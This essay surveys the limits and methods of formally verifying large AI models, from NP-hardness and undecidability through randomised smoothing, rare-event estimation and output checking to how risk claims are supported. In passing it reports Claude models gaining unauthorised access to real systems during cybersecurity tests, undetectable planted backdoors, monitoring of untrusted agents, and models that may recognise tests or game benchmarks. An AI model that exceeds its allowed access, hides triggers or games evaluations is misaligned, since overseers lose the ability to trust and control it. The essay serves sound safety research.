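2. Large models are very large instances of the problem.
3. So nobody can verify a large model exactly.
4. So only approximate methods remain.

The first two statements are true if P ≠ NP and "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The third may also be true, but it doesn't follow from them. The fourth leaves out several options.

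### From all networks to one network

If P ≠ NP, every exact verifier is slow on some networks, but these may not include any that people use. The NP-hardness theorem has no consequences for a single network and a single property, because one of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer immediately, and the difficulty is finding out which one.

The size of a formula can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a SAT solver. Chip designers routinely run SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables. But in 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek needed about two days on 800 processor cores for a formula with fewer than 8,000 variables, which encoded a puzzle about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

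Nobody knows which of these two cases a trained language model resembles, and no theorem shows that training produces networks that are easy to verify. Soltanalian shows that a little random noise in the weights doesn't make every network easy to verify, which rules out one possible reason to expect trained networks to be easy.

There is also reason to expect that some reachability questions about capable models are hard. Suppose a model can reliably check whether an assignment makes a 3-SAT formula true. Let the input set be all prompts that state one particular formula followed by an assignment, and let "yes" be the forbidden output. The model can produce that output exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that could handle all such input sets would therefore solve 3-SAT, up to the largest formulas the model can check. The difficulty comes from the model's ability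 to check assignments, so the weights don't need to be unusual.

Someone can also deliberately design a model so that a question about it is hard to answer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use digital signatures to hide a trigger in a classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, people who can only run the classifier cannot feasibly find an input that activates the trigger. These examples make it unlikely that every question about a large model is easy to answer, but they don't show that ordinary safety properties are hard to verify.

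Approximate methods can fail too. If a verifier's bounds allow each of 128,000 possible next tokens a score between −1,000 and 1,000, it can't rule out any token and has to return "unknown". Because approximating a network's maximum output is also NP-hard, no fast method can guarantee useful bounds for every network.

### Theorems about all programs

A stronger version of the argument starts from undecidability. Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. Many press summaries presented this as proof that complex AI systems cannot be designed without unintended consequences. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that such a proof would be a reason to move resources away from formal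 verification and AI safety.

But undecidability concerns procedures that must judge every possible program correctly. Engineers can instead run only programs that come with a proof of safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that every sound rulebook leaves some safe programs without a certificate. Anyone who relies on a rulebook will therefore reject some safe programs, but not necessarily the one they want to run.

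Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that three strictly defined goals conflict. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A Turing-style argument uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will ever stop, then does the opposite of the answer, or waits forever if no answer comes. A safe system can't answer, because either answer would be false. A human who trusts the system can therefore work out that the program runs forever, and so can answer a question that the system can't.

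The conflict arises only if the system must match humans on every question. A system that declined to answer a few such questions would be just as useful in practice.

### Properties without a formal specification

In complexity theory, the input set X and the target set T are given, but nobody knows how to write down T for much of what people want from a language model.

Honesty, for example, is hard to define formally. A list of forbidden token sequences can't define falsehood, because a sentence such as "The bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Even a definition of falsehood would not be enough, since someone who repeats an error in good faith isn't lying. A formal definition of honesty would have to compare the model's output with its beliefs, and researchers have no agreed way to identify those beliefs from a network's weights and activations.

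One can train a second network to recognise dishonest answers and use it as a judge. The two networks together form a larger network, and "the judge's score never exceeds 0.5" is a linear specification. A proof of this property would bound the judge's scores but would not show that the answers are honest, because any dishonest answer that the judge fails to recognise also satisfies the specification.

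Translating rules from ordinary language is also error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formally verifying language-model agents' plans, finds that automatic translations into formal languages are usually well-formed but often have the wrong meaning. For instance, a system might translate "never delete a file without asking" as "a question comes before every deletion". An agent would then satisfy the formal rule even if it asked, was told "no" and deleted the file anyway.

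An ordinary program can enforce some easily specified properties, such as "the output never contains this password" or "every message goes to an approved address", by checking each output and blocking the bad ones. This requires no proof about the network. Verifying the network itself is most useful when outputs can't be blocked, as in an aircraft that always needs some advisory, or when the property compares several runs, as robustness and fairness do.

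### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose specifying safety in terms of effects on the world. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They argue that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers would have to provide the evidence of safety.

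In the bridge example, the world model would include whether the bridge is open. The specification problem then becomes partly a modelling problem, and the critics focus on the modelling.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. But an analysis cited by Dickson attributes only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software. The proof did not cover the other 80%, which includes risks such as a defective transistor or the landing itself.

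Biology is harder to model than a landing. A proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting conditions are also hard to measure. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to check that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

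One reply to Dickson is that the actual proposals are narrower. One proposal is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires comparing sequences with a list, not simulating human bodies. The reply seems right, and the narrower scope makes such a proof realistic. It also makes the guarantee weaker, because a list can't contain a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

Dickson expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with building models and writing specifications. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. That makes the verifier the most promising of the three parts, but it doesn't provide the model or the specification.

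Later work has moved towards smaller parts of the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research on turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code. It gives the analogy of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not her way of recognising her mother's face. A system limited to what it can program in this way would lose some abilities. The document also recommends building systems from small verified components, from the hardware upwards.

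*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) responds to the modelling objection by proposing that agents learn a world model from experience while building a simpler symbolic version of it, with a measured error between the two. A verifier could then work on the symbolic version and allow for the error. The guarantee would depend on that error staying small in situations the agent has not yet encountered.

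In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### What a million clean tests prove

Other methods, the simplest of which is testing, give weaker guarantees but don't require solving the reachability problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only run the model must try every input in the worst case. A limited number of tests can still support a statement about probability.

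Suppose a model fails with probability p on a random use. The probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is larger than about 3/n, this is below 5%, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After a million such trials, the bound is 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

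The bound holds only if the trials are random samples of actual use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this matters. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. A search through about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no other incident as severe, which makes the rate about 1 in 120 million. But three of the four incidents were among roughly 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible. The rate in that group was about 1 in 47,000, which a million trials without an incident on other tasks would not have revealed.

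Someone also has to notice each failure. In that search, a simple filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. If such a search misses some failures, then some trials counted as free of failures were not.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from any image classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on them, and returns the most frequent class.

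If the most frequent class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, the new classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To see why, consider the set of noisy images that the old classifier puts into that class. Moving the image moves the centre of the noise. Among all sets with probability p, the one that loses probability fastest under such a move is a half-space, whose flat boundary lies at distance R from the centre. Until the centre reaches the boundary, the half-space has a probability above 1/2, so any other set does too.

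For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so neither depth nor attention makes it harder. However, the guarantee covers a different classifier from the original network, one that has to cope with noise and needs many runs per image. Because p is estimated by sampling, each guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, the classifier labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no change of length up to 0.5 would alter the label. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in an image, moves each value by only a third of one brightness step out of 255.

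For text, random deletion can replace noise. Suppose a filter deletes each token with probability 0.9, classifies the remaining text, and returns the majority verdict over many repetitions. If an attacker replaces k tokens, all of them are deleted with probability 0.9^k, in which case the attack has no effect. The probability of any verdict therefore changes by at most 1 − 0.9^k. For k = 6 this is about 0.47, so a verdict with probability 0.99 keeps a probability of at least 0.52 and remains the majority. The guarantee no longer holds for seven replaced tokens, and the filter has to classify each text from about a tenth of its tokens.

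### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

If a failure happens once in a billion uses, ordinary testing will probably never show it. Importance sampling makes the failure more common in the test samples, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model fails exactly when three independent tokens each take a particular value, each with probability 1/1,000. The failure rate is 10^(−9). If one instead samples prompts in which each value has probability 1/2, an eighth of the samples fail. Each failure gets weight (0.002)^3, or 8·10^(−9), so the weighted average is again 10^(−9). A few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

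In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling methods of this kind on transformers with one to four layers. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating it. Importance sampling worked better than extrapolation, and both worked better than plain sampling. But none of these methods proves an upper bound. If there is a second trigger that the altered prompts never make likely, the estimate will almost always be too low.

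In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each of a limited number of prompts is to produce a bad output, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more prompts. This assumes that these highest probabilities continue to follow the same curve.

*Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, analyzes 25,400 coding sessions with AI agents and shows how much predictions depend on the curve fitted to the data. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes. Two curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the typical cost of the costliest session would be about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other.

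### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Someone who understands how a network computes its answer may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Each proof gives a lower bound on the share of inputs the model answers correctly.

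With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, and a computer can try them all. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In simplified form, a computer checks that the largest number gets enough attention in every combination of last number, largest number and one competitor. This takes 64^3 checks, or about 262,000. With ten numbers, there would be about 10^18 inputs, but the same number of checks.

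A proof can be valid even if its explanation of the mechanism is wrong, but the bound will be weak. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, and that a better understanding of the model made the bounds stronger. The main obstacle was the many small deviations from the ideal mechanism. They follow no pattern, so a short proof has to use the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up.

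*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to small networks that learn the multiplication tables of finite groups. The proofs ran about three times as fast as trying all inputs, and they established at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Zhang and colleagues' proofs about single attention heads in GPT-2 are a step towards language models. But nobody understands how a whole large model works well enough to write such a proof for it, and a bound on average accuracy would still allow rare failures.

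### Automata extracted from transformers

Algorithms can answer many questions about automata quickly, so another idea is to replace the transformer with an automaton that behaves in nearly the same way. Agarwal and colleagues do this in two steps for a transformer with one attention layer.

The first step rewrites attention as a recurrent network, which reads the text once and stores only the total of e^score so far and the weighted average of the values so far. Suppose the first token has e^score = 1 and value 6, and the second has e^score = 2 and value 3. The total is then 3 and the average is (1·6 + 2·3)/3 = 4. If a third token has e^score = 1 and value 0, the new total is 4 and the new average is (3·4 + 1·0)/4 = 3. The network can forget the individual tokens. (In the paper's formulas, the last step divides by the total once more than it should, which is easy to correct.)

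The scores depend on the last token's query, which isn't available in advance. With one layer and no positional codes, the network can store a separate total and average for each token in the vocabulary. In deeper layers the query depends on the whole text, so this no longer works.

The second step builds a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that multiplies and adds weights as it reads a text. Agarwal and colleagues fill in a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text and one column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output on the beginning followed by the ending. The table's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states the automaton needs. For example, if the network outputs the number of a's in the text, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending, so the rank is 2 and two states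 are enough.

An attention head whose scores are all equal can compute the share of a's in a text. For this output, the table has infinite rank because it contains entries of the form 1/(i + j), and no row of such a table is a combination of other rows. So no weighted automaton can compute even this very simple attention head exactly, though one can approximate it for texts up to some length.

The table is also far too large. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and beginnings and endings of at most three tokens, it has about 4·10^30 entries, and computing each one requires running the network. Agarwal and colleagues did not try the method on a real model, and they describe the table's exponential growth as a fundamental bottleneck. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest ordinary finite automaton (one without weights) equivalent to a transformer with unique-hard attention can be doubly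 exponentially larger than the transformer.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs have nearly the same distribution as those of a given automaton. For texts of up to three tokens, it would need tens of trillions of samples. The test as stated must distinguish distances just below ε from distances just above ε, which no fixed number of samples can do, so a usable version needs a gap between the two cases. Passing would also be weak evidence about rare failures. With ε = 0.01, the model could still produce a forbidden output 0.5% of the time, or five million times in a billion uses, even if the automaton never produces it.

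### Checking outputs instead of the model

For some tasks, one can leave the model unverified and check only the outputs it actually produces. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a proof assistant's language, a small program can check every step, regardless of which model wrote the proof or why. The same works for computer code that comes with a proof of correctness. Checking the proof is fast even if finding it was hard.

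A proof guarantees only the statement it establishes. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "The program returns a list in ascending order." A specification of sorting must also require the result to contain the same items as the original list.

Actions can be checked in a similar way. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), an untrusted agent proposes a series of actions, and a trusted verifier decides how many of them the system may carry out. If the verifier rejects the first one, a trusted backup supplies a replacement, which the verifier also checks. Every action the system carries out is therefore allowed, whatever agent made the proposal. The proof assumes that an allowed replacement always exists and that the verifier's check is exact, so a learned estimate of which actions are allowed would not be enough.

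According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring agents while they run is the most mature approach in the field and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, its guarantees cover only the next step or a short series of steps. In one study, agents that carry out transactions for customers did not reliably complete tasks safely even when most of their unsafe actions were intercepted. The specification problem returns for an essay or a piece of advice, because no program can check whether it is good.

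### What present safety claims rest on

Developers of frontier models don't claim to have verified them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. Its eight claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, tests of the current models, and monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests would no longer be random samples of actual use.

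METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

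Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more general point that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.
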